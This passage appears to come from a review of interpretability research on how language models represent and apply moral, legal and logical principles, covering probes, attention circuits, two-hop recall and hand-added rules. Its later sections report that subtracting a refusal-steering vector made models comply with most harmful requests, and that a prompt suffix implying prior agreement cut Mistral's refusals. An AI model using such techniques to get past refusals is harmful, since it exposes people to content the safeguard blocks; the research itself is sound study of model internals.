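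The probes were almost always right, even in the first layer, but each category had only 16 test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson was more interested in the angles between the probes' directions. The six directions would nearly coincide if the models had only a general detector for morality, and would be at right angles if the categories had nothing in common. In the smaller OLMo-2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.26, or an angle of 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral features such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality had an average similarity of only 0.013. The similarity between the moral directions came from training, since it rose from 0.06 in the untrained model to 0.34 within 5,000 steps before declining slightly.

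Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the models integrate the six categories, but acknowledges that the shared component might be emotion rather than morality. The comparison is also weak because tense and grammaticality are unrelated features, whereas care and fairness are parts of one subject. Six sports or six kinds of food might show the same similarity as the six foundations, and comparing the foundations with a set like that would test whether a similarity of 0.26 is specific to morality.

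Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The directions did not form these groups in any layer. This is weak evidence against the grouping, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have occurred by chance one time in ten. The most stable pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

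These probes detect topics. Their labels mark whether a sentence concerns care or harm but don't distinguish right from wrong, so training did not require the probes to tell "it is wrong to hurt him" from "it is fine to hurt him". The angles relate the topics to each other, but a relation such as "care is somewhat similar to fairness" is not a moral principle.

Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on dilemmas comes closer to principles, because in a dilemma two of them conflict. In one example, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more of agony. He trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and measured the share of its direction's squared length that lay in the plane of the two foundations involved. For example, a direction of length 1 with components of 0.25 and 0.24 in the plane has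 a share of 0.25² + 0.24², or about 12%. The average share was also about 12%, using the best layer for each pair. For planes of foundations that the dilemma did not involve, the share was 4.4%.

The two foundations contributed about equally, from which Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the conflict and not a judgement that has already settled it. But these probes, too, only had to distinguish moral texts from neutral ones. A detector for texts that mention both suffering and rules would draw equally on both foundations, however the model would resolve the nurse's dilemma. He suggests that the other 88% may represent tension and trade-offs, but also that much of it may be the difference in style between short statements and stories.

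The evidence that the models use these directions is weak. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a foundation's direction from the 7-billion-parameter model, the model continued texts about that foundation differently. Adding the direction had a larger effect the more of it he added. He calls these checks preliminary because he did not compare the effects with those of random directions, and the largest effects came from unnaturally strong additions.

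A model might represent a moral principle properly and still not apply it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and colleagues on what they call moral hypocrisy, a gap between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases. Probing texts for moral content would not reveal this gap, because both kinds of question have moral content.

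### Legal principles and written constitutions

Legal principles are easier to study in one respect, because courts write down which principles decided a case. In an informal experiment on 49 landmark US Supreme Court decisions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each decision depended on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism and privacy. Several open models then processed the facts of each case, and a regression predicted the scores from their activations at the end of the prompt. For models trained to follow instructions, with one exception from the Qwen family, the predictions were more accurate than those for randomly shuffled scores over 99% of the time. This generally did not hold for base models, which have only learned to continue text.

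Base models may have the concepts even though the regression failed on them. The prompt named the five principles and asked how the court should rule, and the activations came from just before the answer began. A model not trained to answer questions may not have gathered the relevant information at that point. Where the regression succeeded, it detected that a principle matters to a case. This is more than detecting a topic, because a case can depend on free expression without using the phrase. But the regression didn't capture what the principle requires, so a judge who upheld a ban on a protest and one who struck it down could get the same score.

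Steering with these directions gave erratic results. Adding a principle's direction in Gemma 2 27B made the principle newly appear in the model's opinion in 11 of 25 cases but lowered its rank in 4. Subtracting the direction removed the principle in 5 cases and made it more prominent in 7. If the direction had carried a premise, subtracting it should not have strengthened the argument from that premise more often than it removed the argument.

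A more direct way to give a model principles is to train it on a constitution, a document that sets out how it should behave. One geometric analysis of a Gemma model trained this way found a region of activation space that contained 310 of 320 reviewed examples, including all 84 in which the model's behaviour score had flipped, but copying a compact pattern from the region was not enough to reproduce the behaviour. The analysis then found a counterpart of the region in a Phi model that had not had this training. This counterpart separated the relevant examples almost perfectly. The analysis also found a weaker counterpart in recordings from the frontal cortex of mice.

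The paper claims only that a similar organisation recurs, not that it has the same coordinates or location in each system or that it causes the second model's behaviour. Even so, the counterparts make it harder to read the region as a record of the constitution's principles, because neither the Phi model nor the mice learned them from that document. The region may instead reflect a distinction that many systems make, which the training then connected to the model's behaviour. The region shows where examples of a behaviour lie, but it has no identified part that could be true or false, as "harming people is wrong" could be.

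## How a transformer's layers apply a rule to its premises

A vector for "every bird can fly" affects a model's conclusion about Tweety only if a later layer uses it. This happens mostly through attention, because attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information from one token to another.

### One inference, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head has fixed matrices that turn a token's state x into a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. To update token i, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of every token up to that point. This gives each token j a score,

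s_j = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j),

and a weight, which is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^s over all those tokens. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream of token i. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head reads, and values determine what it copies.

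A model could complete "Every bird can fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety can" in this way:

1. At "fly", an early head copies in "bird" from the same sentence and marks it as the condition. At the second "bird", another head copies in "Tweety".
2. At the final "can", a head copies in "Tweety" from the token before.
3. In a later layer, "Tweety" in the query of "can" matches "Tweety" in the key of the second "bird", and a head copies "bird" to "can".
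4. In a layer after that, "bird" in the query of "can" matches the condition in the key of "fly", and a head copies "fly" to "can".
5. The small networks between the attention steps, called feed-forward layers, may strengthen "fly", and the last layer gives it a high probability.

The general statement, "every bird can fly", stays at the token "fly" throughout. The final token's state first contains "Tweety", then gains "bird" and later "fly", but it never contains the general statement.

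The head that copies "fly" works like the premise network, so it can also apply an axiom absent from the training data. Suppose a token stores "if P then Q" as (2, 0, 4, 3), the tensor product code from the earlier example, with p = (2, 1) and q = (0, 3). Let W_K have the rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and let W_V have the rows (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The key is then (2, 1) = p, and the value is (0, 3) = q. The same matrices turn the code for "if Q then P", (2, 2, 4, 1), into the key q and the value p.

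If both statements are in the prompt and the current token's query is p, the scores are p·p = 5 and p·q = 3. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the head copies 0.88q + 0.12p = (0.24, 2.76), which is close to q. The head uses the axiom as a premise by unbinding its condition with the key matrix and its consequence with the value matrix, so it never uses the axiom's vector as a single unit.

### Circuits for paths and propositions

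A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. In an early study of a reasoning circuit, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a very small transformer on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. The transformer had six layers with one attention head each. Each prompt listed a tree's edges, then a goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of new trees.

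Each edge, such as "3 leads to 7", is like a premise. The head in the first layer copies the start of each edge to the token for its end, as in the first step of the Tweety example. Probes could not read whole edges from the end tokens before that layer, but read them perfectly after it. The later heads work backwards from the goal. If the last token's state contains 7, a head finds the token that stores "3 leads to 7" and copies 3 to the last token. The next layer does the same for 3.

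To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. Performance stayed close to normal for paths of up to five edges, the longest that five heads can trace. For longer paths, the model also stored partial paths at tokens it no longer needed, such as commas. Replacing the states of those tokens had no effect on performance for paths of up to four edges but a large effect for paths of more than five. A model can therefore store an intermediate conclusion at a token unrelated to its content.

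In this account, the attention heads follow edges upwards without any vector representing the instruction to do so, as Carroll's regress would suggest.

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for circuits in Mistral-7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, all trained on ordinary text. In one of their problems, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. When asked about C, the model should write a short proof that begins "A is true". Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for about 83% of the problems with "or", and Mistral for about 70%.

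If the question is about E instead, the proof should begin with D. The researchers copied the activations of one head at a time from a run with one question into a run with the other, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between A and D. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads that shifted this preference formed four groups. The table describes a typical head from each.

| Group | What the head mainly reads | Average share of its attention |
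|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | the conclusion of the rule that the question is about | over 85% |
| Rule-moving | the variable in the question, where the rule's information now is | about 50% |
| Fact-processing | the sentence that states the relevant fact | about 60% |
| Decision | the correct first word of the proof | about 80% |

Attention weights show only where a head attends, so Hong and colleagues also intervened on the keys. They swapped the order of the two rules in the prompt, which leaves the answer unchanged, and copied only the keys from the swapped prompt into the original run, so that each rule's position had the other rule's key. As expected, this misdirected the rule-locating heads more than any others.

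They also tested whether 13 heads from the four groups were enough. They held all the remaining heads, from the question onwards, at their activations from the run with the other question. The model's preference for the right first word was still 94% as strong as normal. When they also held the rule-locating heads in the same way, the preference reversed almost completely.

This is good evidence that the models retrieve a rule from the prompt when a question requires it. Hong and colleagues call the process lazy because the rule stays at its own tokens and the circuit does little until the question arrives. But small transformers that they trained only on these problems had computed a partial answer by the second layer, so whether the process is lazy depends on how a model was trained.

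The evidence is weaker on what happens after the lookup. The proof starts by citing a fact, so the circuit behind its first word selects premises, and the model draws the conclusion later in the proof. Hong and colleagues also studied mainly where attention heads read. The model's state at the question might contain the whole rule or only a pointer to it, like the pointers that models use to retrieve facts about individuals. Gemma-2-27B has additional heads that attend to "and" and "or", and changing one word to the other had strong effects through them. At least in that model, the lookup depends on the rule's meaning as well as on which letters it contains.

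### Syllogisms by elimination

A circuit can also produce valid conclusions by a method that has little to do with the rule. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The paper counted a completion as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

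Early heads raise B's score because "A are" came before B in the first premise. One head in the middle layers then attends to the second occurrence of B and lowers B's score. Later heads carry the result to the last token, where C now has the higher score. When Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside this circuit with their averages, the model performed as well as before. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters and with "each" instead of "all".

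Kim and colleagues describe the circuit's suppression of the repeated term as a form of error correction, unlike the way an expert applies rules of inference. A mechanism that only suppressed the repeated term would also complete "All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C. That is invalid, because some As may not be Bs. For example, all sparrows are animals and all sparrows are fliers, but not all animals are fliers. Kim and colleagues tested transfer on 15 valid forms, so their results don't show whether the circuit makes this mistake. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate, all of them affirmative. On forms with negative premises, the model's accuracy was between 4% and 59%.

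Content also interferes with the circuit. The identity of A is irrelevant to the choice between B and C, and changing A made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but it considerably reduced the preference for the right answer when they were words. The circuit alone also failed to restore performance on syllogisms with false premises, such as "All people are blond". This matters for the claim that axioms can serve as premises, since many interesting axioms are false. But GPT-2 Medium dates from 2019, and although Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in several newer models, the largest of these had only 1.5 billion parameters.

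### Rules learned from examples

"Every bird can fly" covers anything that is a bird, so applying it involves something like the variable x in "for every x, if x is a bird, x can fly". Yang et al. used sequences of random tokens to look for variables in Llama3-70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and an incomplete third. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of prompts.

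In one account, early heads at the last token of each example find the earlier token that matches it and copy that token's position rather than its identity. The activation at the last token then represents "same as the first" or "same as the second", whatever the token is. Heads in the middle layers use these representations from the finished examples to predict which variable comes next in the unfinished one, and later heads retrieve the token that has that variable's role there.

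Yang et al. separated variables from tokens by comparing prompts in which the same token ended each example but had a different role, such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB). Copying states from one prompt into the other moved the answer towards the rule of the prompt they came from. This worked in early layers at the ends of the examples, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The states at the end of the prompt therefore contain a variable that affects the answer. This variable represents the next item as "same as the first", while the rule ABA remains spread over the examples.

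Correct answers alone would not have revealed these variables. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on transformers trained from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and there were few rules, the transformers first solved the task using simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training.

### Three homes for an axiom

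These circuits take their rules from sentences or examples in the prompt. An axiom can also be in the weights or in a state the model builds while it runs.

| Home | What contains "every bird can fly" | How "fly" reaches the final token | What would remove the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the states of the sentence's own tokens | attention matches "bird" and copies "fly" | deleting the sentence |
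| Weights | a connection from "bird" to "can fly" | a layer adds "fly" when the state contains "bird" | changing the weights |
| Built state | a vector that an earlier layer added to the stream | a later layer combines the vector with "bird" | changing that vector |

Connections in the weights are often in the feed-forward layers, which Mor Geva and colleagues described in 2021 as key-value memories. Each unit's input weights act as a key and its output weights as a value, and both are fixed. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them from the residual stream. A unit that adds "can fly" when it detects "bird" is the rule network, and its axiom is in the weights rather than in any state.

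An axiom stated in the prompt fits the thesis well, because its tokens have states in the residual stream, and the evidence on binding suggests that those states preserve the role of each part of the sentence. But few of the axioms people care about, such as "harming people is wrong", appear in a typical prompt. For the thesis to hold for these, the model must use an association stored in its weights to produce a state that represents the axiom. Work on two-hop questions partly shows when this happens.

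### What surfaces in two-hop recall

The answer to "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" follows from two facts: spiders spin webs, and spiders have eight legs. A model could recall "spider" and then recall how many legs spiders have, or it could have learned a direct link from web-spinning to eight. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether language models take the two steps or use the direct link.

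Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, controlled everything their model learned by training an eight-layer transformer on facts about invented entities and relations. They trained it on every fact individually, and on two-hop questions built from only some of those facts. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions well if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions. If the second fact had appeared only individually, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained, even though the model knew both facts.

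By layer 5, the intermediate entity ("spider") was readable from the model's state. When the researchers replaced that state with one from a different fact about the same entity, the model often still gave the right answer, and did so more often as its accuracy on new questions rose. The failure occurred in the upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced what the upper layers do almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, "spider" does not appear until layer 5, so the upper layers have to retrieve "eight" themselves, and for some facts training had never required them to do that.

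A fact in the weights can therefore be available in one layer and missing in another. A model might learn that birds can fly, but only from questions that mention birds. It might then answer those questions and still fail when it first has to work out that Tweety is a bird. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the model in effect ran the same layers twice. It then generalised to every combination of facts.

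Even when two-hop recall succeeds, the residual stream contains a vector for the entity "spider" but not for the general statement that spiders have eight legs. That statement remains in the weights, which apply it to "spider".

### States that many computations can use

A premise should also be available for more than one purpose. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states with this property in Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once.

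For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in a token's state h_ℓ changes the final states of that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying J_ℓ by a word's output vector gives a direction for that word in layer ℓ. Moving a state along this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word now or later. At any token, only about 25 such directions are noticeably active, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that a few of these directions can form.

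When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question about the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, swaps like this produced the right answer for the new entity 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

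The "ant" direction might already have contained some "6", in which case the model would have inferred nothing from the swap. But swapping the intermediate entity took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model still had to compute the answer. The researchers also represented each entity by a vector found without using these word directions, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6%.

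To test whether different computations read the same vector, researchers replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector while the model processed prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's answer each time. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, possibly because the model's working representation of a small number doesn't match the direction for the number word.

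Other computations use the same information without going through the J-space. After reading a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it name Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. As with the linguist in Stich's example, a model can have the same information both in a form that many computations use and in a form that only one uses.

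The contents of the J-space also depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of regular length, it broke the lines in the right places without any active directions for numbers. When the researchers asked it how long the lines were, or for the first letter of that number, the directions became active, and changing them changed the answer. The thesis depends on built states like this one, although this one represents a number rather than a general statement.

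Removing the ten most active word directions at each token over a wide range of layers reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero but barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then stored the intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that are unusually good at copying these directions between tokens. When the researchers added a concept to the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time. Disabling the top 1% of heads by copying ability cut this rate to 9%, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

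The study shows that a concept such as "spider" or "France" can take part in many inferences, which is what Evans required of a belief, but it doesn't show this for an axiom. Each direction corresponds to a single token, and the J-space combines directions by adding them, so it can't distinguish "every bird can fly" from its reversal. The rest of the state might encode the order, but the swaps changed one concept at a time and did not test for this. A method limited to single tokens could also miss a vector for a whole proposition, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists.

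In one experiment in the study, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in those conversations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. The model's behaviour therefore depended on moral content in its activations that it had not stated. But a direction for "honest" does not express the principle that one ought to be honest. The directions may only have represented the subject, while the principle itself remained in the weights.

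## Adding an axiom to a model by hand

A model's own representation of an axiom is hard to find because nobody knows in advance what it looks like. Some researchers have instead added a rule to a model themselves, without writing it in the prompt. They know exactly what they added, so if the model then draws the right conclusions, something other than a sentence may have served as its premise. This holds only if the model does the inference, rather than the part that was added. For example, a model gets better at arithmetic when a calculator is attached, but the calculator does the multiplying.

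### A logic program that reads the activations

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) attached a small logic program to a language model. A sparse autoencoder first extracts features from the model's activations, and the researchers then use labelled examples to match features to concepts. For example, if a feature averages 0.9 on tokens labelled "bridge" and 0.1 on other tokens, the difference is 0.8. The feature with the largest difference represents "bridge". A combination of several features can also represent a concept.

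When the model processes a new text, the program treats each concept whose activation exceeds a threshold as a true proposition. It then applies rules written by a person, such as "if bridge and San Francisco and USA, then Golden Gate Bridge", until nothing new follows. Finally, it steers the model by adding the direction for a derived concept to the residual stream.

The researchers tested this on three sets of reasoning problems. In PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement about invented creatures follows, which takes one, three or five steps of reasoning. ProverQA has more natural language and a third possible answer, "uncertain". In Rail2Country, the model must name a country from a description of a train whose cars have the colours of its flag. The harder version describes the colours indirectly, for example "painted like a tomato" instead of "red". The table gives the percentage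 of correct answers, with GPT-4o, a much larger model, for comparison.

| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama with program | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma with program | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, 3 steps | 50.8 | 95.6 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
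| ProverQA, medium | 33.6 | 91.0 | 29.8 | 91.4 | 65.4 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, comparisons | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |

The gains are large, but the model did very little of the reasoning. In one PrOntoQA problem, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, shumpuses are impuses, impuses are zumpuses, and no zumpus is fast. The models without the program received all of this as text. In the other setup, the program received the rules, and the model received only the question, "Answer True or False: Alex is not fast." The model's activations could not have contained the axiom that every lempus is a vumpus, because that rule was not in its input. The program worked out the answer and pushed the model towards "True" or "False" along a direction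 that the researchers had picked by hand.

This also explains why accuracy hardly changes between one step and five, since a program that chains rules correctly makes no more mistakes over five steps than over one. The instruction-trained versions of both models could not chain the rules themselves. When the researchers gave them the same structured rules as text, the models scored between 48% and 51% on PrOntoQA, where guessing gives about 50%.

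Most of the remaining errors on Rail2Country seem to come from the steering. With Llama, the system detected the colours perfectly when the text named them, yet only 74.7% of the final answers were right. It got Romania right every time, Nigeria 5% of the time and Austria never. With Gemma, it got Nigeria and Austria right every time. The rules were the same for both models, so the added "Nigeria" direction probably didn't make Llama write "Nigeria". The instruction-trained version of Llama did better without the program. It scored 91.3% with named colours and 83.7% with comparisons when it wrote out its reasoning four times and the researchers took the most common answer.

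The flag rules also raise the problem of binding. France is "blue and white and red" and the Netherlands is "red and white and blue", but these conditions are equivalent in propositional logic because order doesn't matter in a conjunction. Yet when the text named the colours, the system in Llama identified France with 100% accuracy and the Netherlands with 90%. It must therefore track the order of the cars somewhere outside the rules as written.

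Helff and colleagues also tried rules closer to moral principles, such as "if terrorism, then unsafe". The best version classified texts with a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 57.9% for single features without the program. This test measured only whether the program marked a text as unsafe, and the model did not have to use that label.

### An implication inside a layer

Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, put the rule inside the network. To make a model follow "if P, then Q", the method adds the term

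q · σ(pᵀh − bias)

to the output of the attention step in one layer. Here h is the combined output of the attention heads before the layer's last matrix, and pᵀh is another way of writing p·h. The function σ is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. If h lies far enough along p, the layer adds q to the residual stream, and if not, it adds nothing. This has the same form as the update of the rule network.

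The vectors p and q are computed from average states. Suppose the average state is (3, 4) when the condition holds and (2, 0) when it doesn't. Then p is the part of (3, 4) perpendicular to (2, 0), which is (0, 4), rescaled to (0, 1). The vector q is the average state when the model behaves as desired, minus the average state when the condition holds but the model doesn't behave that way.

Kalajdzievski built several such rules into the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B Instruct, using 100 examples for each. The table gives accuracy on three tasks. The last column is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others.

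| Rule | Original model | With the rule | Version without threshold | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If an answer contains a hallucination, reply "yes" | 53.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% | 98.9% |
| If the text lacks the information, decline to answer | 61.8% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 61.9% |
| If a request is harmful, refuse | 61.7% | 85.0% | 94.8% | 99.8% |

The version without a threshold adds q(p·h), which is equivalent to changing the layer's matrix W to W + qpᵀ. The added term qpᵀ is the implication matrix discussed earlier, which produces the fallacy of denying the antecedent when "not P" has the state −p. The choice of p largely avoids the fallacy here, because the average state without the condition scores 0 along p instead of a negative number, so the matrix adds nothing on average. Individual states without the condition can still score a little above or below zero.

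A fourth rule made the model reason step by step when it recognised a mathematical problem. Without the test for this condition, the rule added q to every state, which increased the average length of answers to non-mathematical questions from 47.5 to 100.3 tokens. With the test, the average was 47.8. Both versions reached 72.2% of the accuracy that the model has when the prompt explicitly asks for step-by-step reasoning, up from 55.5% for the original model.

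To find out how much of the behaviour came from the added term, Kalajdzievski split the probability of the desired behaviour into two parts:

(chance that the detector fires) × (chance that q then works) + (chance that the detector does not fire and the original model behaves as desired).

If the detector fires in 90% of cases and q works in 90% of those, the first part is 81%. The second part was very small when the condition was present, so the added term accounted for almost all of the desired behaviour.

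The rule still depends on the original model's ability to recognise a harmful request, for p, and to refuse one, for q. Mistral refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in their plain form, but only 61.7% when the prompt ended with a phrase that made the model seem to have already agreed. The rule restored a connection between two abilities the model already had, but the model didn't work out what follows from a general statement. Like any single unit with a threshold, the added term also can't perform modus tollens.

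Kalajdzievski points out that negation and implication are enough to build any formula of propositional logic, so a researcher could add a second term for modus tollens and further terms for other inferences. A person would still have to think of each rule. One variant in the experiments also added "if not P, then not Q", which turns the conditional into "if and only if". That makes sense for refusals, since a model should answer harmless requests, but with "every bird can fly" it would wrongly imply that nothing else can.

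### Arithmetic on symbolic vectors

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, decoded whole problems from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 17, a trained linear map turns the last token's state into a vector symbolic code, which uses circular convolution, written ⊛, to bind each digit to its place. For the question "What is 842 mod 910?", which asks for the remainder when 842 is divided by 910, the code is

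n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + problem type ⊛ modulo.

Unbinding this code with n₂ and then with "hundreds" gives a noisy vector that is closest to the vector for 9. Once the system has recovered all the digits and the problem type, an ordinary Python function computes the answer. A second linear map turns the answer into a state of the kind Llama uses, and the system averages it with the original state. If the problem type doesn't closely match any type in training, the system doesn't change the model's state.

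On average, the method solved 15.4 times more problems than step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning. In an early version of the paper, Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that accuracy rose from 0% to 97.5% on finding the last three digits of the product of two numbers of up to three digits each, and from 3.0% to 65.3% on finding the remainder of a squared number. The rules of multiplication were in the Python function, so these gains are not evidence that Llama can reason from those rules.

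The decoding is more informative about the model. At layer 17, the linear map got 1% to 2% of digits wrong, depending on their place. In Llama's vocabulary, a number such as 842 is a single token, so the model must have learned which digit the token has in each place. By the end of the question, it had also combined both numbers and the operation in one state.

The code is a sum with one term for each digit in its place. If separate linear probes can detect each digit in each place, a single linear map can add up the matching terms and produce the code. The experiment therefore supports the claim that digits and places are linearly readable, but it doesn't show that Llama binds digits by circular convolution, because the researchers chose that form of binding themselves.

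Later work replaced the linear map with a more powerful decoder, a transformer that reads several hidden states (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026, *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*). Dhanraj's thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (2025), reports that a transformer decoder got an average of 0.05 digits out of three wrong, compared with 0.5 for the linear map. But the transformer decoder did best around layers 1 and 2, where the language model has barely begun to combine the parts of the question, while the linear map did best around layers 17 and 19. The transformer decoder was probably doing some of the combining itself, which would make it more accurate but weaker evidence about what the language model represents.

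The three methods place the rule, and the work of applying it, as follows.

| Method | Where the rule is | What applies the rule | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivationReasoning | a logic program | the program | features for what the question mentions, and the wording of the answer |
| Logical implication steering | two vectors and a threshold in one layer | the added term | recognising the condition and carrying out the behaviour |
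| Symbolic vectors | a Python function | the function | the numbers and the type of problem, and the wording of the answer |

In each case, components that the researchers added derive the conclusion from the premises, so the success of these methods doesn't show that a model can reason from an axiom in its activations. The methods do differ from steering along the logical subspace, which only amplified what the model's state already contained.

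### What an added vector does to attention

The model itself can draw inferences from an added axiom only if a later layer detects and uses it. A vector added to the residual stream could change where attention heads attend, through the queries and keys, or what they copy, through the values.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) separated the two routes for vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, they added the vector at every token in one layer to make the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make the model comply with harmful ones.

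To block the first route, they ran the model without the vector each time it was about to produce a new token, and recorded all its attention weights. They then ran it with the vector but forced it to use the recorded weights. To block the second route, they did the same with the values. They also removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values, and its direct contribution to the feed-forward layers.

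| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 8.83% |
| Changes in the values | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward layers | 45.17% |

In Gemma, for example, subtracting the vector made the model comply with 80% of harmful requests. It still complied with 74% when the attention weights were held fixed, but with only 6% when the values were held fixed.

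Part of this result follows from adding the same vector s at every token. The score that token i gives to token j becomes

(W_Q(x_i + s)) · (W_K(x_j + s)) = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)·(W_K s) + (W_Q s)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q s)·(W_K s).

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they cancel when the head turns scores into weights. Only the third term can change where the head attends. Each value becomes W_V x_j + W_V s, and the weights add up to 1, so the direct effect on the head's output is a constant shift of W_V s wherever the head attends, as in the bias network. Real models rescale states and mark positions, which makes both results approximate.

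Adding the same vector at every token is enough for refusal, because refusal is the same behaviour whatever the request is about, but it is not enough for "every bird can fly". The vector could raise the probability of "fly" through the attention values, but it would not mark any one token as the place to look up what birds can do.

Adding the vector at a single token, rather than at every token, can change how a head divides its attention. Suppose a head gives one token a score of 2 and another a score of 0, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a vector raises both scores by 4, the weights stay the same. If it raises only the second score, the scores are 2 and 4, and the second token gets a weight of 0.88. To add a premise that a head can look up, one would therefore have to put it at a particular token, in a form from which the key matrix extracts "bird" and the value matrix extracts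 "can fly".

The finding doesn't rule out such a lookup. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, in one layer of each model, and refusing doesn't require a lookup. The rule-locating heads in the circuits for "A or B implies C" did respond to changed keys. But successful steering with a vector at every token is poor evidence of a lookup.

The study also complicates the idea that a concept has one direction. The researchers obtained refusal vectors by three methods, one taking the difference of two averages and two using training. Pairs of vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through almost the same parts of the network. The researchers could set 85% to 96% of each vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. The entries that mattered overlapped between methods far more than chance would predict. So two vectors that look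 quite different can have the same effect because they agree in a few important entries, and low similarity between two candidate directions for an axiom would not show that they represent different things.

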